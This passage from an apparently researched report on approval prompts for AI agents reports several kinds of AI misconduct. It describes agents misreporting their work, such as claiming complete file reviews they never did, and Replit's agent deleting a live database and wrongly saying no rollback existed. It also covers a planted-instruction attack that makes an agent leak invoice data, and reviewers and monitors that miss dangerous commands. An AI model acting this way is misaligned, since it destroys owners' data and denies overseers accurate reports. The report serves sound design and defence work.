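The rules participants chose explain much of this. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four kinds of action. So most of them put off their decisions until the prompts appeared, and then mostly said yes. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, 148 went ahead. Participants had approved 133 of those at a prompt, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

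Private information is the clearest example. Nothing the participants had asked for required the agent to read their messages or bank records, so a "never" rule would have stopped this overreach without blocking any of their requests (*B* was zero in the expected-loss comparison). Yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask", and ten chose "never". They didn't know what would happen that day, though, and keeping the option open must have seemed sensible.

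The high approval rate among participants who set rules in advance is harder to explain. They approved 66.8% of the overreach they were prompted about, compared with 40.3% among people who approved each action and 46.1% with automated review. Selection probably explains some of the gap, since people who felt strongly about an action could have blocked it with "never" and would not have seen the prompt. But it can't explain why this group blocked less overall, because its 39.6% blocking rate includes the automatic blocks. Participants also changed their minds. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to a similar example before the day began, then set an "ask" rule and was prompted about the real request. They approved 24 of these requests. Yan did not collect reasons, but perhaps people who have just set up rules feel that the risky part is over. They reported feeling in control, but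 so did the other two groups.

The automated reviewer flagged every case of overreach for human review, and people then approved nearly half of them. Letting the reviewer block everything it flagged would have prevented that overreach, but it would also have blocked three required actions, including the traveller's $35 ride to the airport.

The experiment has several weaknesses. It has a single author, and the day was simulated. The standing-rules group was also small at first, so Yan added later recruits to it without random assignment. These additions don't seem to explain the result, because the gap between standing rules and approval of each action was wider in the original random sample, at 25.0 points, though only 16 people in that sample had set rules.

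A more basic difficulty is that some users may have welcomed the overreach. Of the 34 people who approved each action, 30 let the agent call the airport, which is hard to call a failure of protection. Leaving out the phone call, people with standing rules still approved 60.7% of the overreach they saw at the prompts, compared with 32.4% for people who approved each action. But a tired traveller may also want a $25 lounge pass. Yan's figures measure how often people held the agent to its task, which is only loosely related to how often they were harmed. The same caution applies to the 59.6% in the baker's sums.

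### Rules that decide something

Choosing "ask" postpones the decision to a moment when the owner has less time, so Yan concludes that it is not a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never", although it looks like the careful choice. The setup screen should therefore show her what each choice leads to, with a few examples of what the agent would ask and an estimate of how often.

Broad categories also make it hard to choose "allow" or "never" in advance. "May the agent spend money?" covers both the airport ride and the lounge pass, so "allow" permits too much and "never" blocks too much. Engineers make the opposite mistake and allow too much. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and Anthropic reports that many of these rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. Narrower rules could help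 both groups. Yan suggests basing them on the amount, the recipient, the purpose or the type of data, but did not test whether people would then choose "ask" less often.

A spending cap is probably the easiest such rule for an owner to set, because she already thinks in amounts. The expected-loss comparison suggests where to set it. If the invented prices and the 2% risk stay fixed and only the possible loss varies, the rates from Yan make asking cheaper than proceeding once the possible loss exceeds about $139, and refusing cheaper than asking above about $2,220. With the rates from Anthropic, the limits are $400 and about $1,070. An owner could therefore let the agent spend small sums freely, require it to ask about medium ones and forbid large ones, choosing amounts that suit her business. She also needs a cap on the total, or the agent could make many purchases that each stay under the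 limit. The cap should be set where the agent can't override it, for example on a prepaid card.

A rule about deletion can work the same way. "Delete only what you can restore for 30 days" settles nearly every case, so the agent has to ask only about permanent deletion. A ban on all deletion would stop it from removing even a duplicate file. For actions the agent can undo, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the owner can cancel but doesn't have to respond. A countdown only suits actions that do no lasting damage if the owner misses the message.

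Software still has to recognise which actions a rule covers, and it makes mistakes. Yan built a classifier that reads each tool's description and decides what the tool does, such as spending, sending or deleting. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the forbidden tools and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. It made most of the dangerous misses with high confidence, so sending only the doubtful cases to the user reduced the miss rate only from 14% to 11%. The test set contained many deliberately ambiguous tools, and ordinary ones may be easier to classify. Even so, a designer shouldn't rely on such a classifier alone to protect an owner's bank account.

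Owners don't have to write all their rules on the first day. After the baker has approved four payments to the same flour supplier, the agent could ask whether it may pay that supplier's invoices up to $300 from now on, while payments to anyone new still need her approval. Yan recommends such rules, which the system proposes and the user confirms. They have an advantage over rules made in advance because the owner has seen the cases she is deciding about.

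They also carry a risk, because if she approved those four payments without looking, the proposed rule would make her inattention permanent. The agent should therefore ask her about the rule separately, list the past payments, include a limit on the amount, and let her withdraw the rule later. Yan also cites a test with simulated users in which a rule that suited one case did not always suit the next.

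### Predicting the owner's answer

An agent could go further and infer an owner's permissions from her past answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried this for permissions to share personal data. They asked 205 members of the public in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. For each piece of data a tool requested, participants could choose to always share it, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it.

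Like Yan's participants, these people avoided final decisions. On average they chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%, so they wanted the assistant to ask again for more than half. They were most willing to commit on entertainment, where they chose "always" for 55.6% of requests, and least willing on finance, at 22.2%.

A language model then predicted people's decisions from their earlier decisions, some facts about them, and suggestions based on what similar people had decided. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Without any earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%, and adding decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised that by 10.8 points.

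That is less impressive than it sounds, because about 69% of the decisions in the data were grants, so a program that always said yes would have been right 69% of the time. The data also contained only "always" and "never" decisions. It excluded all the cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again, which are presumably the hard ones.

Wrongly granting a request also matters more than wrongly refusing one, and the predictor would have granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused for good. Using only its most confident predictions would have made it more careful, since these were right 94.4% of the time, but they covered only 25.9% of the requests, and the user would have had to decide the rest. Accuracy averaged 97.6% for the fifth of users whom it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth whom it predicted worst. The users in the worst-predicted group tended to be more cautious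 in some areas of life than in others. A predictor is therefore more likely to misjudge an owner who, quite reasonably, shares her calendar freely but guards her accounts.

Even an accurate prediction of what the owner would share can lead to a bad decision. Wu and colleagues found that people often shared more than the task needed. When the assistant asked for unnecessary data that participants wrongly believed was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A predictor that learns from such answers will repeat them. For now, it seems safer to use predictions to suggest a rule that the owner can confirm, or to answer requests where a mistake would do little harm, such as a request for her taste in music.

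### Whether agents know when to ask

Fixed rules can't cover every case, so the agent also has to notice when it lacks something it needs. In the expected-loss comparison, this means estimating *p*, and a poor estimate can lead to the wrong choice even if the other figures are right. With the rates from Yan, an agent that estimates the baker's 2% risk at 0.5% will delete the orders without asking.

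DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how eight language models handle this choice. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking, and then either acted on the prediction or escalated. In the main test, the researchers told the model in each case how accurate its prediction was likely to be, so they could find the level at which it switched from escalating to acting.

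The stated accuracy at which models switched from escalating to acting on their own varied widely, and neither size nor model family predicted it. GPT-5-mini switched at 53% and the smaller GPT-5-nano at 91%, while Llama 3.3 70B mostly escalated even at the highest accuracy. When the models were not told their accuracy, their inferred estimates of it were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%, depending on the model, while the inferred estimates ranged from 76% to 97%.

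Telling a model that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation helped in some cases. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%, but to 78.8% when the model could also reason at length before choosing. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both. After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen chose correctly almost every time when given the accuracy figure. Without the figure, it invented one and chose correctly about 84% of the time. Real agents seldom receive such a figure. The models tested were also mostly small or older, and current ones may judge themselves better.

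Before an agent can ask about a fact or preference, it has to notice that the information is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could ask a simulated human, which supplied a missing piece whenever a question targeted it. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask.

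The models failed in different ways. The two OpenAI models seldom asked questions and built on their own assumptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed more gaps in the database tasks, but many of its questions were too broad to get an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, resolving 61% of the gaps, but resolved only 35% on the programming tasks. The researchers' score penalizes both unresolved gaps and unhelpful questions, since an agent could otherwise find every gap by asking about everything. An agent that resolved four out of five gaps but asked 50 questions would score 14.5%. The researchers also trained a smaller model by rewarding well-aimed questions, and it then asked better questions and solved more tasks.

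The tasks were for engineers, and the simulated human always knew the answer, so the benchmark can't show how an agent would treat the baker. But some of the missing information was the kind any owner would know. One database task asked for the number of "quick" pit stops in motor races without defining quick. An agent working for a bakery might similarly not know what counts as a large order. If it guesses wrong, it will produce a tidy report with the wrong numbers, and the baker will have no reason to doubt it.

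In another test, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of each database task but no access to the database. It resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had looked at the data, although outright contradictions were often visible from the start. A questionnaire on the first day will therefore miss most of what the agent later needs to know. It is better for the agent to read through the orders and settings first, without permission to change anything, and then ask its questions.

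An agent can also turn to a stronger model when it is unsure. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes an agent that keeps updating its estimate of its own success as it works and hands over to the stronger model when the expected benefit is large enough. This spares the owner a question, but the paper proves that the method's performance still depends on how closely the agent's estimated chances of success match its actual results. Most of the paper's evidence comes from simulations.

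Agents judge their own uncertainty so unevenly that the owner's protection shouldn't depend on that judgment. Payments above the cap, permanent deletions and messages to new recipients should trigger a question or a block however confident the agent is. The agent can also ask about other actions when it is unsure. Because two models from the same company can differ as much as GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, a designer who switches models should first run a set of old requests through the new one to see which it would carry out without asking.

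## Writing a request the owner can judge

The owner has to be able to judge a request from what the agent sends her, but many approval prompts contain little more than a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked people's files, or had a flaw that would let them. The way users reviewed the agents' actions contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make a real decision. A few cases involved both.

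In one example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex has to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a single file. It shows the user a one-line script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches for both words, and it offers to stop asking about that kind of command. It could describe the effect in one short sentence, such as "In the file foo, 'hello' becomes 'replaced'." Short commands can be just as obscure. Approving the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" runs whatever the file setup.py contains.

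Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so the people who struggled with these prompts probably included many engineers. The counts can't show how often people struggle with them, because people mainly publish the cases that went wrong.

Some products ask for confirmation at a sensible moment but choose that moment by the wording of the command. Lovable, a service that builds apps from written descriptions, asks before its database editor runs a statement such as DELETE, DROP or ALTER. An ALTER statement might add an empty column or remove every customer's allergy notes, and an owner can't tell which from the word alone.

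### The parts of a request

A full request covers what the owner originally asked for, what will happen, what it will cost, whether she can undo it, what else she could choose, when she has to answer, what the agent will do if she doesn't, and how she can check the result.

The agent should begin by quoting the owner's instruction word for word. She may have given it weeks ago, and a paraphrase could contain the agent's misunderstanding. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they had wanted, as well as whether the agent was allowed to take it. They were engineers, but an owner has even more reason to start from her intention, since she knows it better than the agent does.

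The owner also needs to know what will happen to things she recognises, such as customers, messages, photographs and money, with the exact recipient or amount. Yan's experiment used such descriptions and put the tool's technical name in a "more info" pop-up. That seems sensible, because an owner who knows an engineer can still show them the details.

Even a free change may close the owner's shop for an hour, take up her evening or put some orders at risk, so the request should include these effects as well as the price. Counts are more useful than adjectives because she can't check a technical judgement like "low risk", but she can work out what she might lose from "37 unfilled orders could be damaged". If the agent has no basis for estimating the chance of damage, it should say so.

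The agent should explain to the owner how it would undo the change, how long that would take, the deadline for doing so and what it would not restore. A yes or no isn't enough, because a repair can be possible but difficult. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether people recovered their files, the damage was permanent in 40%, took considerable effort to repair in 29% and was easy to repair in 31%. Some actions can't be undone at all. If a password leaks, for example, restoring the old files won't make it secret again.

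Agents can also be wrong about whether something can be undone. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was using it to build an app. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that no automatic backups existed, but there was a backup that he could import. The Stack observed that he seemed to believe the agent, although Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive then announced better rollback and an automatic separation between test and live databases.

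If an agent wrongly says that a change can be undone, the owner might approve the change because of it. The software company GitLab tests some of its database backups every day by restoring them and checking the data, according to *Restore/Backup Runway-managed Cloud SQL*. GitLab also suggests making an extra backup before a critical change. An agent can do both before it asks for approval, then tell the owner when it last restored the backup and what it found.

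The alternatives have to come from the agent, because an owner who can't do the technical work is unlikely to think of them. The agent should be able to carry out each one if she chooses it. One of them should be "not now", with an explanation of what will happen if she waits. Medicine has long treated doing nothing as an option. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2001) defines decision aids as helping people choose among options "including status quo". The owner also needs a chance to choose that option once it has been mentioned. *Generating the perception of choice*, which examines how doctors list options, includes a neurologist who mentions that they could "not do anything", then recommends further investigation and moves on before the patient can reply.

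The baker also needs a deadline and the reason for it. The agent should distinguish between a deadline someone else has set and one it has chosen to allow time for its own work. The payment provider's Friday cutoff is fixed, but the agent might ask for an answer by Wednesday to leave time to repair a fault. If the baker sees only "reply by Wednesday", she can't tell how much a day's delay matters.

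If the owner doesn't reply, the agent might go ahead or keep waiting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent notify the user before a medium-risk action and allow a short time to cancel, perhaps 30 seconds, but stop before a high-risk action until the user answers. Either notice may look like an ordinary message on her phone, so the agent should say in one sentence what it will do if she doesn't reply.

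Finally, the agent should tell her how to check the result, preferably somewhere the agent can't edit. The most important evidence belongs in the message itself, because people often don't open links. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites a study in which people clicked on an AI system's sources 22–28% of the time. People who look at the evidence seem to decide more independently. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants agreed with an AI system's advice in 50% of the cases where they reported using the evidence, and in 64% of the cases where they didn't. But people who already doubted the advice may have been more likely to look at the evidence, so the evidence may not have caused the difference.

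### Testing four kinds of prompt

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these parts together, using actions that look harmless until someone connects them to earlier steps. In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. But an attacker has planted instructions in a supplier's note, and because of them the agent fills a file called report.csv with the complete rows of every invoice. It then requests permission to send the auditor this file. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains what the user wanted to keep private.

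The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact particulars, such as the file and the recipient.
- The log also included the user's original instruction and a list of all the earlier steps in order of time.
- The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the decision. The original instruction came first, then the exact action, and a statement just above the buttons connected the action to the steps behind it.

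For the invoices, the ledger's statement began, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Participants could open the steps that supported it. The ledger did not include the fact that the action broke the user's instruction, because that would have given participants information that was not in the log.

Each volunteer judged 12 requests about email and calendars, documents or purchasing, which made 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were harmful.

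| | Conventional prompt | Detailed prompt | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Reported workload (higher is heavier) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

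People approved far fewer unsafe requests with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate ones, so general reluctance may explain a small part of the change. Their confidence also matched their accuracy best with the ledger.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Adding the exact details reduced unsafe approvals by 11.7 points and made each decision take about seven seconds longer. Adding the original instruction and the earlier steps reduced unsafe approvals by another 10.8 points. With 20 people per interface, these figures are rough, but they suggest that a designer with little time should start by naming the exact file, recipient and amount.

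The ledger could be much better than a log with the same facts at preventing unsafe approvals, or slightly worse. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger's advantage in comprehension is also uncertain. People were probably faster with it, by about five seconds per decision.

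The ledger gave no advantage when the harm depended on a connection across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger, the same as with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed for these cases and that a diagram or step-by-step explanation might work better, but they didn't test either.

The study did not specifically recruit people without technical skills, so its results may not hold for a baker. She would also see far fewer harmful requests than the participants did, and may stop reading once she is used to approving. Both the log and the ledger took at least twice as long as the conventional prompt, and participants found them much more work. A full request therefore makes sense when a decision could lead to a serious loss, while a request about a $6 parking ticket needs only the amount and a yes-or-no question.

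### Using a record instead of the agent's account

The ledger was designed to take its facts from a monitor that records which tools the agent uses, what they do and where the contents of each file came from. It never relies on the agent's own description, because agents' summaries can be clear but are often inaccurate.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, then compared each agent's report with a record of the files it had opened. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times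 as often as those that had opened every file.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that in real programming sessions, an agent's final report referred to only about one action in eleven. That isn't necessarily a fault, since an owner doesn't need to read about every file the agent opened. More worryingly, the further the agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. An owner would need to hear about those departures. The study can't show how often the reports were false, because the model that checked individual claims was too generous. The researchers also judged 99 of the claims by hand, and rejected 37 that the model accepted.

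Both studies examined coding agents' reports on finished work. Nobody seems to have measured how accurately agents describe an action when asking permission for it, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a study of agent failures by Hasan and Biswas, who recommend tying status reports to the commands the agent ran, the changes in the files and checks of the system's actual state. The same rule can apply to requests. Ordinary software can fill in the number of orders, the recipient and the time of the last tested backup, and the agent can write the sentences around them.

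A monitor also makes mistakes. In tests without participants, the one built by Hossain and colleagues detected 89.2% of 120 harmful situations. It detected 69 of the 80 situations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 when the researchers hid part of the record. The owner should be able to see when the monitor lacks evidence. The researchers also warn that a confident but wrong summary could make people less careful. Their study with volunteers did not test this risk because it used only correct summaries.

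Sometimes the agent can make its changes in a safe place first, so that the owner can judge the result. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. YoloFS uses its own record to list the files the agent has added, changed, deleted or renamed. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and YoloFS kept the changes from the other three separate so that the user could still reject them. This could have helped the user whose family photographs disappeared in a desktop clean-up. It can't help with an email or a payment, which takes effect when the agent sends it.

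### What medical decisions show about laypeople

A patient who can't perform a knee replacement, or tell whether a surgeon is performing it properly, can still decide whether to have one. Doctors often support such choices with decision aids, which explain the decision, describe the benefits and harms of each option, and help patients work out what matters to them. The evidence for these aids is much stronger than for any format for an agent's request.

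The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. Compared with usual care, people who used an aid scored 11.9 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale and were 1.94 times as likely to judge the risks accurately. They were also 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their informed values, although the reviewers were less certain of this result. Aids made no difference to regret. They added about 1.5 minutes to a consultation when doctor and patient used them together.

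These results make it reasonable to ask the baker about outcomes. She doesn't have to understand databases to choose between closing on Wednesday and risking some failed payments, just as a patient doesn't have to understand surgery to weigh pain against a long recovery.

But the comparison fails in several ways. Decision aids suit choices that depend on preferences, where there is no "correct" medical option, and they complement a clinician's advice, as *The Meaning of Screening* points out. Whether a database change will preserve the orders has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the baker's preferences.

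A patient also chooses among treatments that qualified people have judged suitable and will carry out. The agent's options may have had no such check. In a software company, specialists would check them. GitLab's *Database Review Guidelines*, for example, describes a first review by a database reviewer and a final one by a database maintainer. The baker cannot do the specialists' review, however clearly the agent words the request.

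The agent may also have less evidence to draw on. A decision aid can use the outcomes of many earlier patients, while the agent may be making this particular change for the first time. The trials also provide less evidence about people who read with difficulty than an agent's designer might want. When Cochrane announced the previous edition of the review, it called for more research on people with lower literacy.

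### Whether to recommend an answer

A recommendation saves the owner effort, and the agent may know things that she doesn't. *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* cites evidence that patients whose doctor makes no recommendation can be less satisfied with their decision and less certain about it. But it also cites evidence that a recommendation can outweigh what the patient originally wanted.

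Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues (2021), in *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally*, measured how a doctor's remark in favour of one treatment affected the preferences of 684 people, nearly half of them patients. Participants imagined being the patient in a video where a doctor described two treatments. In some versions, the doctor added that patients do very well on one of them. Participants then marked their preference on a scale from 0, for that treatment, to 10, for the other. The average was 5.3 without the remark and 4.7 with it.

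That is a small shift, but participants who heard the remark didn't report significantly less room to take part in the decision. If an owner responds in the same way, asking her whether she felt pressured won't reveal much. Real consultations can be more one-sided. In *'So Let's Go On Like This?'*, a study of care for people with multiple sclerosis, patients agreed rather passively with the advice they received and generally didn't ask about other options. People can defer to software too. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research in which people relied on an AI system's advice even when it conflicted with their own assessment and with expert advice.

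Neutral wording doesn't guarantee careful answers, however. Yan's prompts deliberately recommended nothing, and people still approved much of the overreach.

*Show me the evidence* describes two ways to make people think before they agree. The system can ask for the person's judgement before revealing its answer, or it can give evidence for and against each option without choosing one. Asking first works well when the choice depends on the owner's preferences. The agent could ask the baker whether she cares more about losing orders or about closing the shop, and then tell her which option fits her answer. It can also remind her that the choice is hers. When the doctor in the videos explained that the patient's view mattered, participants rated their room for involvement slightly higher, at 5.2 instead of 5.0 on a seven-point scale.

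When an agent asks for permission to take a risk, it seems best to give the facts without recommending a yes. If the change failed on a copy of the database, the agent should fix it before asking for permission. If a doubt remains, the agent should recommend waiting, because an owner who follows a mistaken warning usually loses some time, while one who follows mistaken encouragement may lose her data. The studies of doctors and patients didn't test this advice with agents, so a designer should treat it as a starting point.

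The agent shouldn't disguise a technical question as a recommendation. If it tells a baker, "I recommend method B for storing payments. Do you agree?", the baker still has to choose a method.

### The bakery's database request, before and after

The agent's original request for the database change might have looked like this:

> Approval required: schema migration on table "orders" (ALTER TABLE, 2 columns). Proceed? Yes / No

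Before rewriting the request, the agent should make the change safer. Netlify, a web hosting company, warns that renaming or removing a database column can cause errors while a site switches to its new version, and recommends changes that also work with the old version. So the agent can add the new payment fields and leave the old ones in place. It can then try the change on a separate copy of the shop, as Lovable advises its customers, and test a backup. The shop still has to close for an hour, and the change will be harder to undo once new orders arrive, so the baker has a decision to make.

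With invented details, the new request could read:

> In March you asked me to "keep the shop taking card payments and never lose an order."
>
> On Friday, the payment company will switch off the connection your shop uses for card payments. To move to the new one, I need to change how the shop stores its orders. May I do this tomorrow, Wednesday, from 9 to 10, the hour you told me was quietest?
>
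> The online shop will be closed for that hour, so you may miss an order or two. The 37 orders you haven't filled yet could be damaged. I made the same change on a copy today, and all 37 came through with their dates, cakes and allergy notes.
>
> Until the shop reopens, I can put everything back in about ten minutes. I tested this today. After that, going back would remove any new orders, and you would have to enter them again by hand.
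>
> You could also choose Thursday from 9 to 10, but that leaves less time to fix a problem before your busy evening. If you choose "not now", the shop will work as usual until Friday, and then customers won't be able to pay.
>
> Please answer by 8 tomorrow morning. If I don't hear from you, I won't change anything, and I'll ask again at noon.
>
> To check the result, print your list of unfilled orders just after 9, when the shop has closed. When I've finished, compare it with the list in the shop and place a test order.
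>
> Yes, Wednesday / Thursday instead / Not now

With the new message, she is deciding whether to accept an hour's closure and a risk to 37 orders, rather than whether to approve a migration. The test on a copy is evidence that the change works, but it can't replace a specialist's review. Her instruction comes first because the proposal could break part of it. She said never to lose an order, and she may want to hold the agent to that.

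The agent writes "37 orders" instead of "table 'orders'" because the owner knows what a lost wedding cake would cost her. It mentions the allergy notes because their loss would be easy to miss. The order count, the test result and the time needed to restore the backup should all come from the shop's software.

A baker who was busy on Wednesday and could only answer yes or no might have refused, not knowing that this would stop her payments on Friday. The new buttons match the real choices, and none is highlighted. The message still slightly favors Wednesday, since the agent proposes it first and gives a reason against Thursday, but that reason is a fact she can weigh.

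The agent can't alter the printed list later, so she can use it for comparison. She prints it after the shop closes so it includes any orders from early that morning. The agent asks for the login code separately.

The owner's approval should apply only to the change the agent has described. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again if the details of an action change after someone has reviewed it. If the agent finds on Wednesday morning that it also has to remove the old payment fields, it needs to repeat the test on a copy and send her a new request.

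## Keeping requests within the owner's attention

The rewritten message about the bakery's database takes about a minute to read. The baker can spare that for a decision that puts 37 orders at risk, but if forty such messages arrived every day, she would soon approve them without reading them. This decline in attention after many similar approval prompts is called approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both name it as a core vulnerability.

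### How the load builds up

Zhong and colleagues found that some users switch to automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Attention drops further when the prompts look alike. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar ones.

Harmful requests are also rare. Suppose one request in 500 is harmful and the baker gets 18 a day. She will meet a harmful one about every four weeks, and in between she gets the same result whether she reads the requests or not. Nobody knows the real rate for a bakery, but when Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that outside developers run on Claude, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

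Each request also interrupts the baker for longer than it takes her to answer. She has to wash her hands, find her phone and remember what the agent was doing, and afterwards she has to find her place in the recipe. Six requests spread over a morning therefore disrupt her work more than the same six sent together.

### The evidence from Claude Code

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The company thinks the high approval rate suggests that many users click by reflex. The 97% alone is weak evidence of this, because most prompts probably concern safe commands that a careful user would also approve. The contrast with plans is more informative, though people may reject a plan simply because they want something else built.

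Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text shown in the prompt was different, so nothing dangerous could run.

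The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's reviewer blocked it in 937 (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and let through only six that they refused. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, so human review would have added almost nothing to automated review.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop may reflect fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Fatigue also can't fully explain the approvals, because testers approved more than four out of five dangerous commands even early on. Sending them fewer prompts would not have prevented most of those approvals.

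There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to the baker. Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had nothing of their own to lose from a bad command. They were also developers, according to a chart caption that Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes in his response. The baker would understand less of a raw command, but she might check a request about her own orders more carefully.

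Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompting, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in content the agent reads. Independent researchers who tested auto mode's reviewer found that it missed more in ambiguous cases.

Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Its safety systems flagged a set of sessions from May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

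Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off.

Some programmers say they have become less careful about reading agents' permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* combines interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of the requests. The researchers suspect that more people have become less careful than the survey shows, since few like to admit it.

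But 76.6% also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. They seem to ration their attention, and a designer can help by making serious requests easy to recognise. An owner needs more help with this than a programmer, because she may not know which technical requests are serious.

### Lessons from hospitals and browsers

Repeated alerts were a problem in hospitals and web browsers long before agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a 2017 study of how workload and repeated alerts affect clinicians who use software that warns them about a patient's care. The paper proposes checking for a similar effect in people who work with agents, since a person who disagrees with the agent less and less over the day may be tiring.

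People tend to accept web consent boxes that resemble familiar boilerplate, according to research that Hossain and colleagues review. Few people read or understand the permission screens that appear when they install an app. How often people ignore a browser security warning depends strongly on its design.

Appearance probably matters for agents' requests too. If a request to delete every customer record looks like a request to pay for parking, the owner will approve it with the same quick tap.

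Other lessons from hospital alarms carry over less well. A patient may get worse if a nurse ignores an alarm, but nothing happens if an owner ignores an approval prompt, as long as the agent waits. The risk is instead that a tired owner will approve too quickly. In this respect a prompt is more like a browser warning, which also blocks a person from something she wants. A hospital can also share its alarms among several staff, while the baker has to answer every request herself.

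### Why more prompts can protect less

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when an agent sends more and more of its actions to a reviewer who tires. The reviewer's reliability after *n* requests is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can judge before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

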